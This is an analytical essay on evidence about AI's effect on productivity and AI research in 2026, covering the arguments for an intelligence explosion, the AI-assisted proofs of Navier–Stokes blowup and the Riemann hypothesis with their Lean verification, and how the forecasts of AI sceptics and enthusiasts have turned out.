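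The developers had expected AI to cut their task time by 24 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20 percent of their time. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, said the team did not yet have a good explanation for this misjudgment, according to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* ("Does AI really make coding faster?"). He also pointed out that time is only one aspect of productivity.

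The result applied to people who already knew their code extremely well, working with the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) began a second experiment that August, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
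| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Taken at face value, the new figures suggest a modest time saving, though both confidence intervals include no effect. METR does not trust the figures because too many developers avoided working without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20. Another completed none of the tasks he had to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off some developers. Those who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

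Most of these problems would hide a benefit, so METR thinks the true saving was probably larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an independent reanalysis, finds speed-ups from 5 to 25 percent depending on the context. Its overall estimate rises to about 20 percent when the missing tasks and developers are filled in using assumptions that deliberately favour AI.

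The developers' reluctance to give up their tools, even for $50 an hour, does not by itself prove that the tools are useful. Participants in the first trial also liked their tools, which slowed them down. That 2025 result is no longer a good guide to what current agents do, but no trial of the same quality has produced a newer figure.

Outside programming, the best-known results also come from older systems. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support workers and found that they resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour with an AI assistant, with the least experienced gaining most. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records. Chatbot users reported saving about 3 percent of their time, and neither their earnings nor their hours changed measurably. Both results can be right, because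 support workers answer similar questions all day and can use an assistant for more of their job than most people can.

### Measurements inside the AI companies

The most detailed evidence on the agents of late 2026 comes from companies that build them. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, and the heaviest tenth of users used $23,000 or more. In a survey, researchers said they would give up 30 percent of their team's computing power, or 40 percent of its staff, to keep the agents for three months. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices, and the 2025 trial showed that people can misjudge how much their tools help them. But the benefit these researchers claim is much larger than the 20 percent that participants in that trial believed they had gained.

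OpenAI also estimated how often agents finish research tasks on their own:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The technologist Naam contrasts such figures with METR's time horizons. He calculates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools. At Google, the figure is about nine minutes. Forecasters infer horizons 33 and 41 times as long from benchmark scores. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled programmers who are new to the code, and an expert on that code can be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference leaves a factor of three or four unexplained, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor.

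Naam also argues that AI is improving at real work much more slowly than forecast. OpenAI's table doesn't fit this claim very well. The odds of success on tasks of two to four hours rose from about 0.30 to 0.85 in seven months, nearly tripling, while METR's old seven-month trend would have doubled them. But his claim is about 80 percent reliability, so the two findings are compatible. If an agent fails one short task in five because nobody explained the task properly, the agent can get much better at long tasks while its 80 percent horizon hardly moves. The comparison over time is also uncertain, since researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved.

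### The argument for an intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, set out the classic argument for runaway progress in 1965:

1. An "ultraintelligent" machine is one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines than people can.

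Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Good's conclusion does not follow from his premises alone. Even if each machine designs a better one, the improvements could shrink. If the first adds one unit of ability, the next half a unit, the next a quarter, and so on, the total gain never reaches two. Good also treats intelligence as a quantity that can keep rising, an assumption that two well-known essays from 2017 attacked.

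Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of acorns, which few people could do, and a calculator is far better than anyone at arithmetic, so he thought "smarter than humans" had no clear meaning. He also criticised "thinkism", the belief that thinking alone can solve problems. Nobody could work out how to cure a disease just by reading everything known about it, because some of the necessary experiments have not taken place, and cells and patients take time to respond.

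François Chollet, in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, argued that intelligence is always adapted to a particular body and environment, so a human brain in an octopus's body would probably not do well. He also argued that most of what people can do comes from their civilisation's language, books and tools, not from individual brains. Very clever people seldom achieve anything extraordinary, since opportunity and circumstances limit them too. Chollet added that science already improves itself by producing better tools for research, yet in his view ever more researchers and money have produced only steady progress.

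Chollet supported part of this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. Like the proof that human behaviour is too hard to learn, this argument leaves out the order in the actual world, which lets one method do better than others on most of the problems we care about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, replied in roughly this way the same year. He added that human brains evolved for very different lives from ours and yet can design spacecraft.

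Kelly's and Chollet's points about the dimensions of intelligence don't refute a narrower version of Good's argument, which needs no single scale. If AI becomes very good at the work of improving AI, such as writing code, designing experiments and interpreting results, the argument requires only that the improved systems be better still at that work. Other abilities, such as a squirrel's memory for where it buried its nuts, are irrelevant. The environment also matters less than it would in biology, because AI research is done mostly on computers.

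What remains is the question of whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Here is a simple model. AI does all the research, and doubling its ability doubles the speed of the work. Each further doubling takes more work than the last. If the first takes a year, the others take:

| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
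|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 9 months | 7 months | 5 months | 4 months |
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 3 times | 18 months | 27 months | 41 months | 61 months |

The first row shows an explosion. All the doublings, however many, would fit into four years, so only something outside the model, such as the supply of chips, could stop it. The second row shows ordinary exponential growth. In the third, AI keeps improving itself forever, but ever more slowly. Chollet's observation about science amounts to a claim that the real figure is high. Nobody knows the figure for AI research, though in METR's notes Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss an economic model of whether the feedback could sustain itself.

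Experiments are a further obstacle, because a faster thinker may still have to wait for computers to finish running them. Kelly's objection to thinkism therefore applies to AI research in a weaker form. It applies fully to what comes afterwards, since even an excellent designer of AI systems would not know the outcome of a drug trial that nobody had run.

### What AI is doing to AI research

By late 2026 there was evidence on the early part of this process. On 5 November METR published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after more than two months with the company's internal data. Google DeepMind had reported on its own progress in October, as Decrypt described in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. OpenAI published figures in September and November. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested one skill that research needs,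 choosing experiments. They measured different things:

| Subject | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Growth in a combined benchmark score since October 2025, compared with the period before | 1.9 times as fast |
| Google DeepMind | Growth in its internal capability index | Steady, with no significant speed-up |
| OpenAI | Growth in its version of the same kind of index since August 2025 | 16.4 points a year, against 14 in Epoch AI's estimate for the field since late 2024 |
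| Claude Opus 5.5 in *TasteVal* | Experimental computing power used, compared with the best human attempts | 2.3 times as efficient |

The figure for Anthropic has a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about as well. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

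The comparison also depends on the baseline. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the earlier growth may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the speed-up falls to 1.4 times when the calculation includes models from all developers. METR gave two possible reasons: Anthropic's earlier scores understate what its models could do, or its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

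AI may have caused only part of the speed-up. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This need not contradict METR's claim about training compute, since a company can spend more on staff and small experiments without speeding up the growth of its training runs.

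Anthropic's staff gave a much higher estimate. In informal polls they said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and in May METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. But the 12-fold and twofold figures could both be true. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole goes only 1.8 times as fast, and even if AI did its half instantly, the overall pace would only double.

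Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to verify. He said in a statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. That reason is plausible, but outsiders still have to take METR's judgment largely on trust. METR took no payment from Anthropic, which makes it a more credible source than the company itself.

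Google DeepMind's result suggests the opposite. AI wrote most of its production code, yet its capability index kept rising at the old rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon did score above the trend, but the company credited more computing power and organisational investment. In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, by then the head of Google DeepMind, said that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The interview is weaker evidence than the index because it offers a judgment about causes, not a new measurement. It may also describe later work. And AI could contribute a great deal without making the index rise faster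 if other sources of progress were declining.

OpenAI's figures are closer to Google's than to Anthropic's. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, but cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep up with the rise in code and experiments. By October, according to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), staff said that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had still come mostly from people. One pretraining specialist, however, said that an agent had suggested important ideas. The growth of 16.4 points a year is 17 percent above Epoch's 14, but the two figures cover different periods and sets of models, so the difference is weak evidence of acceleration.

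OpenAI's researchers think they are still better than AI at judging which ideas are worth trying, and *TasteVal* provides evidence on this ability. In each of eight open-ended tasks, a person or model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent always ran the experiments, which separates the choice of experiments from programming skill. Jaffe and Sherburn compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

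That result is surprisingly good support for the view that AI can take over research judgment, and evidence against it remaining a human speciality for long. But Jaffe and Sherburn had set the tasks, and *TasteVal* did not test whether AI can choose which problem is worth months of work. A researcher at an AI company also has to make that choice, with no score at the end to show whether another problem would have been better.

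A doubling in the pace of progress would be large, but it wouldn't yet be Good's explosion. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defined "rapid acceleration" as more than three times the earlier rate. We also can't tell from a single speed-up which row of the table on doublings we are in. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR did not see a significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work. Anyone who extrapolates has to assume that the next doubling of AI's research ability will help as much as the last, even as people and computing power account for more of the remaining delay.

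The scores METR relied on also come mostly from tasks that are easy to check. If training improves performance fastest on such tasks, Anthropic's models could be getting better twice as quickly at mathematics and programming, but much more slowly at deciding whether a client should settle a lawsuit.

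## The mathematical proofs of 2026 as a test case

Mathematics has the strictest automatic check of any field. In the autumn of 2026, language models helped to solve two of its most famous open problems. Both are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of the seven since 2000. People had solved only one of them before. The two proofs are a hard test of the view that language models only rearrange text or can't sustain a long argument.

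### The two results

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The open question was whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that it can. *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes an example in which the fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force sets it moving. A vortex forms, shrinks and spins ever faster, while the total energy stays finite.

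According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, nearly 100 AI agents first spent about 50 hours on a related problem. About 10,000 agents then worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. Another model took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Credit is in dispute because OpenAI began after hearing rumours about related work by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result, in which the flow breaks down without any outside force.

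The same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026) gives a simple version in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. The number of primes up to n is very close to what it would be if each whole number x had an independent 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, and the error never grows much faster than √n. Up to one million, the estimate is about 78,627 and the true count is 78,498, so the error is 129, while √n is 1,000.

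Mathematicians usually state the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, whose zeros determine the errors in that estimate. Apart from one well-understood family, all the zeros should lie on a single line, where the real part is 1/2. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into three steps:

1. A certain weighted total over the primes up to x stays below x^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε can be as small as one likes. This holds throughout certain stretches of numbers, arbitrarily far out.
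2. A zero to the right of the line would push the total above that ceiling, so there is no such zero.
3. The zeros are symmetrical about the line, so there are none to the left either.

The first step is the hard one. Alpöge started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who had given a proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. The new proof replaces it with a long chain of "theta lifts", transformations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* summarises an explanation by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein, in which a central idea is to construct objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. (A whole number divisible by a million, for instance, is either zero or at least a million in size.)

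A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a rival draft by Alessandro Masullo. Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, called it "all human, with no AI". Masullo had worked on the problem for nearly 12 years and was aiming at a wider family of functions. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that his 940 pages are unfinished. Page 522 contains a note to himself to state and prove the main theorems, and within hours readers had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. If Masullo succeeds, he will have shown that a person could prove the hypothesis without AI, but that would not diminish Claude's contribution to the other proof.

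### What the Lean check establishes

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper, and no person has read all of it. A small program called the kernel checks such code by applying fixed rules of logic to each step, without the guesswork of a language model.

"Checked in Lean" can still mean less than it seems to. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has promoted Lean for years, explained why in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He gives a short piece of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that, for positive whole numbers, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false. He also found that of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 came with code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that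 it did.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared a day after Alpöge's announcement and went through four conditions:

| Question | What could go wrong | Result for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the right one? | It may contain a slip, like the false version of Fermat | Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library |
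| Does the code compile? | Some files may contain errors | Dozens of people compiled it successfully |
| Does it prove that statement? | It may prove something weaker | Two independent tools found an exact match |
| Is the proof valid? | A bug in the checker may let a false step through | Several checkers, in different programming languages, accepted it |

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Lean has had serious bugs, but the same bug is unlikely to occur in several separately written checkers. Two of these checkers also have a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false result. This is better evidence of correctness than most published mathematics has.

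The check doesn't show why the theorem is true, who had the ideas, or how many attempts failed. Anthropic has not released the full logs, so outsiders have to rely on Alpöge for much of that history.

### An attempt to debunk the proof

On the day of the announcement, Jennifer Nielsen, who has master's degrees in physics and philosophy, wrote online that she might have found a fatal flaw in the proof. On 23 November, after the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified the proof, she wrote that the code "does not prove Riemann" and linked to a preprint of her own. Singal found that accounts with about 170,000 to 264,000 followers had reposted one of her messages, and that Gary Marcus had helped spread her claims.

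It was reasonable to doubt the proof on the first day. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong. Even Aaronson, who expected the proof to stand, wrote that he wasn't completely sure. But once the proof had been checked, a critic had to identify which check had failed, for example by finding a mistake in the formal statement. Root.cz reported at the end of November that nobody had documented a fundamental error.

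Singal spends much of his article on Nielsen's credentials. She had presented herself as a current doctoral student, but the University of Kansas told him she was not. She had also claimed to have solved several other famous problems. These are good reasons to check her claims before reposting them, but a real flaw would have invalidated the proof no matter who found it. The better answer to her is that anyone with a computer that has about 100 gigabytes of memory can rerun the checks, one of which takes less than half an hour on a large machine.

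People who reposted her claims seem to have treated the proof as a test of whether AI companies exaggerate. Companies often do, but that doesn't affect whether this code compiles. Some enthusiasts made the opposite mistake and announced that AI had solved the problem alone, which Alpöge never claimed.

### Human guidance and special tools

Marcus's own essay, *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026), is much more careful. Marcus calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but objects to what people infer from it. He argues that Alpöge guided the work over months and that, as far as he can tell, current AI couldn't have done it alone. The work also relied on Lean and Mathlib, which he says have no equivalent in medicine or business. He therefore compares the result to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, an astonishing use of brute force that didn't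 generalise to much else.

Alpöge's account supports the first point up to a certain stage. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge writes that he had the idea of combining two techniques from a simplified problem and found the right setting to try it in. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me". Claude suggested how long the chain of theta lifts should be, about √X steps for a sum over numbers up to X. Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, so his account calls for some caution, though most mathematicians who want credit for a famous proof would be tempted to exaggerate their own part.

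It is harder to say whether Claude needed Alpöge. In August it had produced a lesser result about how many zeros of the zeta function lie on the critical line. Anthropic says the employee involved contributed little beyond messages such as "keep going". According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and used 60 copies of itself to vet its work. The mathematician James Maynard saw no way to get from those methods to the Riemann hypothesis, and the eventual proof took a different route, which Alpöge had helped to choose. Marcus is therefore right that a person made important choices. His claim that no current AI could have managed without one is only a guess, because nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the company tried that.

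The second point is also correct as a description. Mathlib has nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 700 contributors, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. But mathematicians also build on theorems that others have proved, and nobody thinks less of their reasoning for it. Lean's other role, checking proofs, is more distinctive. Neuroskeptic (2026) explains in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science* that a system using Lean can try all kinds of approaches, keep only the small results that pass Lean's checks, and build on those. Few other fields have a comparable tool.

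The comparison with Deep Blue is the weakest part of the argument. By 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, had cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, and Rubinstein had explained its core in 15 steps. Nobody could have shortened the proof like that if it had worked by checking an enormous number of cases. The *search* for the proof may still have involved brute force, since many attempts must have failed. Marcus also wrote, two days after the announcement, that he had not heard of any new technique or concept in the proof. That was fair then, but explanations published since describe connections that surprised mathematicians.

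### Whether a proof must give understanding

De Toffoli and Duede raise a different objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They think a proof should be something mathematicians can share and understand, and should give them insight into why the theorem is true. Part of their reason is that people who follow a proof no longer have to take anybody's word for the result, whereas hearing that a computer has accepted 17 million lines of code still leaves them relying on testimony, however reliable the computer is.

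Buzzard said soon after the announcement that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". According to *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had argued that summer that his profession should care less about being first to prove something and more about digesting proofs. Hales, by contrast, says he values mathematics for its consistency and its reliability in support of science, and a formal proof provides those whether or not it enlightens anyone.

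People have started to digest this proof. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2 December 2026) gives a short derivation but doesn't derive the key arithmetic bound, which belongs to the hard part. Two long versions in ordinary mathematical language run to 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI wrote much of both, and no one has yet reviewed them fully. If mathematicians finish this work, the argument Claude found will become a proof by De Toffoli and Duede's standard too, though Claude will have done nothing further. Their standard therefore seems to measure what mathematicians have gained from the argument, rather than what the system that found it can do. The argument's failure to meet that standard so far is a good reason to withhold some of the celebration, but it does little to show that language models can't do mathematics.

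### A warning named in advance

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, thinks the result is alarming. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, he says that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the obvious warning sign of dangerously capable AI. Sceptics therefore can't say of this result, as they could of earlier ones, that AI companies tried many famous problems and announced the ones that happened to be easy for machines.

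He is right that this removes a common source of bias. But a warning sign also has to indicate what we want to be warned about. People picked the Riemann hypothesis because they assumed anything able to prove it could also do much else, as many once assumed about chess. If a system that still benefited from a mathematician's judgment about what to try could prove it, that assumption may have been wrong.

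Yudkowsky partly allows for this. He compares the result to a company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent, when a weapon needs about 90. He worries about the process, which he expects to work for "anything you can definitely test", including improvements to AI itself. That forecast covers only testable work, so it is a narrower claim than saying superintelligence has nearly arrived. It is still a forecast, because testing a new AI design takes expensive experiments whose results are never as conclusive as a proof.

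Timothy Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, considers two interpretations of the proof without choosing between them. It might mean that superintelligence is terrifyingly close. Or the ability behind it might not extend much beyond mathematics and programming, so that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. He adds that proving theorems resembles some of the work of improving AI, so AI progress might speed up even if the ability is that narrow.

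### "It only recombines text"

Aaronson's title mocked people who call language models "stochastic parrots", but many readers missed the joke and scolded him for insulting the models. The joke works against the slogan taken literally, because the proof was not in any text for Claude to copy, and stitching sequences of words together at random would never produce 17 million lines that pass a kernel's checks.

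A more moderate version is that language models recombine existing *ideas*. That is at least partly true of this proof, since theta lifts, Stepanov's method and most of the other ingredients were already well known to specialists. But Tao had said in March that proving the hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. Finding such a connection is recombination of a kind, and mathematicians have won their highest prizes for it. Anyone who uses "recombination" to separate machines from people therefore needs to name something people do that this proof lacks. Inventing a whole new theory might qualify, and so might deciding that a question is worth asking, since Riemann posed this one, not Claude.

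The sceptical argument that holds up best is that Claude depended on people. It learned from human writing, used a human-built library and started from a human plan. None of this settles whether Claude understood the proof in Searle's sense, and a sceptic can accept every line of the code and still doubt that it did. But the sceptic can no longer use the supposed lack of understanding to predict that a model will fail at original mathematics.

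### "It cannot reason over long chains"

Yann LeCun's formula treats every error as permanent. Under that assumption, a system would need an error rate below about one in 25 million lines to have even a 50 percent chance of writing the proof's 17.4 million lines correctly. Nobody believes that Claude is that accurate, but its errors weren't permanent, because Lean rejected the bad steps and Claude tried again.

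So the general claim that systems built on language models can't carry out long arguments is false. They may still need an outside check to do it reliably, and Alpöge's project contains some evidence for this. Experts trust the project's Lean code completely, but the same collaboration also produced a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages in ordinary language, which Alpöge thought too unreadable to publish. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he also warned in a footnote that his own account of Claude's part, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

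OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October suggests that the need for checking is a matter of degree. More than half the papers came without Lean code, and a sign error led to the retraction of three of them. That is under one percent, though experts have probably not examined all the others closely. Much of the models' unchecked mathematics seems to be right, but readers can't tell which papers to trust without checking them.

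### "It will not generalise"

The claim that success in one area of mathematics would not carry over to others has turned out to be wrong. Navier–Stokes is about fluids, the Riemann hypothesis is about primes, and OpenAI's papers cover many other areas. At the end of November, the company Axiom Math announced an extension of Alpöge's method to further zeta functions, though its proof assumes three outside results that still need to be checked against the published theorems.

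The proofs are much weaker evidence about fields outside mathematics. Neuroskeptic, a neuroscientist, argues, much as Kevin Kelly does against "thinkism", that a lack of proofs almost never holds up biology, which depends on data that nobody can trust as completely as a proof. Better mathematics may help physics sooner than biology.

Marcus makes the same point about business by quoting the journalist Jeremy Kahn's remark that solving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract. That is true of the theorem, but not necessarily of Claude, which, unlike Deep Blue, can at least draft a contract. Somebody would have to test Claude on negotiations to find out whether the methods that produced the proof are also making it a better negotiator.

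## How the predictions of sceptics and enthusiasts turned out

Sceptics and enthusiasts both like to quote each other's failed predictions. But a forecast often becomes famous because it went badly wrong, so famous failures are weak evidence of how often either side is right. Better evidence comes from forecasters who published a list of dated predictions and later scored all of them, and from surveys that asked many people the same question in advance.

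### Promises that came due

AI research began with the 1956 Dartmouth workshop. In their funding application, the organisers told the Rockefeller Foundation that ten men could make "a significant advance" in two months in areas such as machines' use of language, as Obsolete's *In Defense of "Artificial Intelligence"* recounts. In 1957 Herbert Simon, who took part in the workshop, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. In 1965 he predicted that within 20 years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

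Two of the Simon forecasts that people quote as failures came true about 30 years late. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem from the 1930s, in 1996, and Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. Simon's forecast about all human work has still not come true.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in 2016 that people should "stop training radiologists now", since deep learning would obviously do better within five years. In Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), Gary Marcus wrote that AI had not replaced a single radiologist. In a June 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), Hinton said he had overlooked that cheaper scans lead to more scans. If AI halves the time a radiologist spends on each scan and hospitals then order twice as many, they need as many radiologists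 as before. Hinton said he had also based his idea of the job on a former student who read scans all day and never talked to patients.

Townhall, an opinion site, cites a projection that the number of radiologists will grow by about 26 percent over the coming decades and concludes that AI mainly makes people more productive, but one profession isn't enough evidence for that conclusion. Hinton still thinks software is taking over the work his student did, so his error was mostly to treat one task as the whole job.

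The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a record of 20 predictions about driverless cars by major executives, dating from 2017. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that 18 of them had come due and none had come true. Brooks was probably looking for hype, but he compiled the list before he could know how the predictions would turn out. More recent promises have also fallen short. In October 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company's robotaxi service in Austin would grow to 500 vehicles by the end of the year. By November he was talking about doubling the original fleet of 30.

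Forecasts about language models have missed too. In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single person by around the end of 2025, a remark reproduced in Marcus's *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. According to Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), published on an anonymous website, the claim "quietly became" one about Anthropic alone when the time ran out. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so Amodei seems to have been right about the direction but too early.

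Companies had also promised that agents would join the workforce in 2025. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport found that no other kind of work got agents equivalent to those for programming. He describes ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website.

### Things AI was not supposed to manage

Minsky also made a famous mistake as a sceptic. In 1969 he and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest neural networks were severely limited, and they doubted that more complex ones would do much better. Marcus, who shares many of their reservations, calls those doubts "unduly pessimistic" in hindsight. Enthusiasm for neural networks cooled for over a decade.

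Some later doubts were more specific. In January 2022 Yann LeCun said on a podcast that no text explains that an object on a table will move if you push the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this from text. GPT-4 could answer such questions the following year. Bender and Koller's prediction that a pure language model could not learn to add had failed even sooner. These examples are as selective as the famous failures of the enthusiasts, because people rarely remember a sceptic for naming a task that machines still can't do.

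Marcus's forecasts are harder to score. In *Deep Learning*, a 2018 paper, he wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", and he dated his first warning to 2012. The text of his 2022 essay is more cautious than its title. He wrote that deep learning was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns", and that bigger models were not improving much at truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. In one of his examples, GPT-3 was given a story in which somebody with a cold adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and it continued with "drink it. You are now dead."

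If Marcus's essay predicted that deep learning would soon stop improving at reasoning, it was wrong. But he later said, in Leah Hoffmann's interview *'Not on the Best Path'* from around the turn of 2025, that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. He also said that companies doing big training runs were not getting the results they expected, and that generative AI doesn't work for formal reasoning.

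In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that o3 scored 87.5 percent on the first set of ARC puzzles, using a very large amount of computing. GPT models had taken four years to get from 0 to 5 percent. OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public puzzles, which weakens the result somewhat, but anyone extrapolating from the earlier trend would not have predicted the jump.

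Marcus can reply that o3 owed its gains to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, not to more pretraining. This defends a claim about "pure scaling", the term he used in a February 2025 Fortune headline, but not the claim that deep learning had hit a wall, because this kind of reinforcement learning is deep learning. He has also long argued for combining neural networks with symbolic software, such as conventional programs and logic. The success of models that run code or check proofs in Lean gives that view some support, although a neural network still writes the code and the proofs.

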